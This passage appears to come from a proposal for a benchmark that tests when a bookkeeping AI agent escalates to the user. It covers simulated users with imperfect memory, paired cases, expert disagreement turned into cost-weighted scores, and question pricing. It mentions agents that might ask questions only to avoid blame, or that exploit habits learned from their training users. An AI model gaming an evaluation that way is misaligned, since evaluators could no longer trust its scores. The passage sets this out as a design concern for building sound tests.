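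The simulated user in this test shouldn't always know the answer, as the one in HiL-Bench does. The user might remember a lunch for a week and forget it by December, be wrong about one deposit in ten, or say yes to a legal question they can't judge. A fixed record should determine what the user knows on each date, and a language model should supply only the wording, because otherwise the simulated user may invent helpful facts. Researchers could estimate realistic rates of forgetting by asking freelancers about their own old charges and comparing the answers with their receipts.

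The test would penalize the agent for a wrong entry even if the user had approved it, so the agent would gain nothing by asking only to avoid blame. Some kinds of user should appear only in the final test, so that an agent can't do well just by learning the habits of the users it trained with.

Testing the agent on pairs of nearly identical cases would show whether it responds to evidence or only to large amounts. In one version of the records, the cousin's signed loan agreement is somewhere in the email, and in the other it isn't. The agent should find the agreement in the first version and ask the user in the second. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar medical benchmark, with controlled changes to each case, a choice of four actions and a cost-weighted score.

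### When the experts disagree

Someone has to decide the right treatment for each entry, and accountants won't always agree. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rejected any gap without a single clear answer. A bookkeeping test that did the same would leave out many of the entries it most needs, such as the photographer's film-making course.

Several accountants should first review the same records independently. Each would write down how they would treat the entry, how sure they are, and any fact that would change their mind. They would then read each other's reasons, which should remove plain mistakes. If they still disagree because they assume different facts, the agent should ask the user about those facts. If they disagree only about the law, the agent should refer the entry to an expert or explain the choice to the user.

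If an agent records an unclear entry without asking, the test can score that choice by treating the split among accountants as a rough probability. Suppose three of five accountants call the electrician's work a repair, two call it an improvement, and recording an improvement as a repair costs $400. The agent would be charged 0.40 × $400 = $160 for recording a repair. Five accountants are too few to measure a probability precisely, so the test should also report how the ranking changes if the split is four to one.

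Accountants may also disagree about whether an entry is worth a question, often because they value the client's time differently. Test designers can calculate the label from the accountants' probabilities, the amount at stake and a stated price per question, and shouldn't have the accountants vote on it.

The agent should also be given that price, and the test should run each agent at more than one price. If a question costs $20 instead of $5, a good agent will ask fewer small questions but still ask about the deposit. An agent that asks the same questions at both prices is following a habit learned in training.
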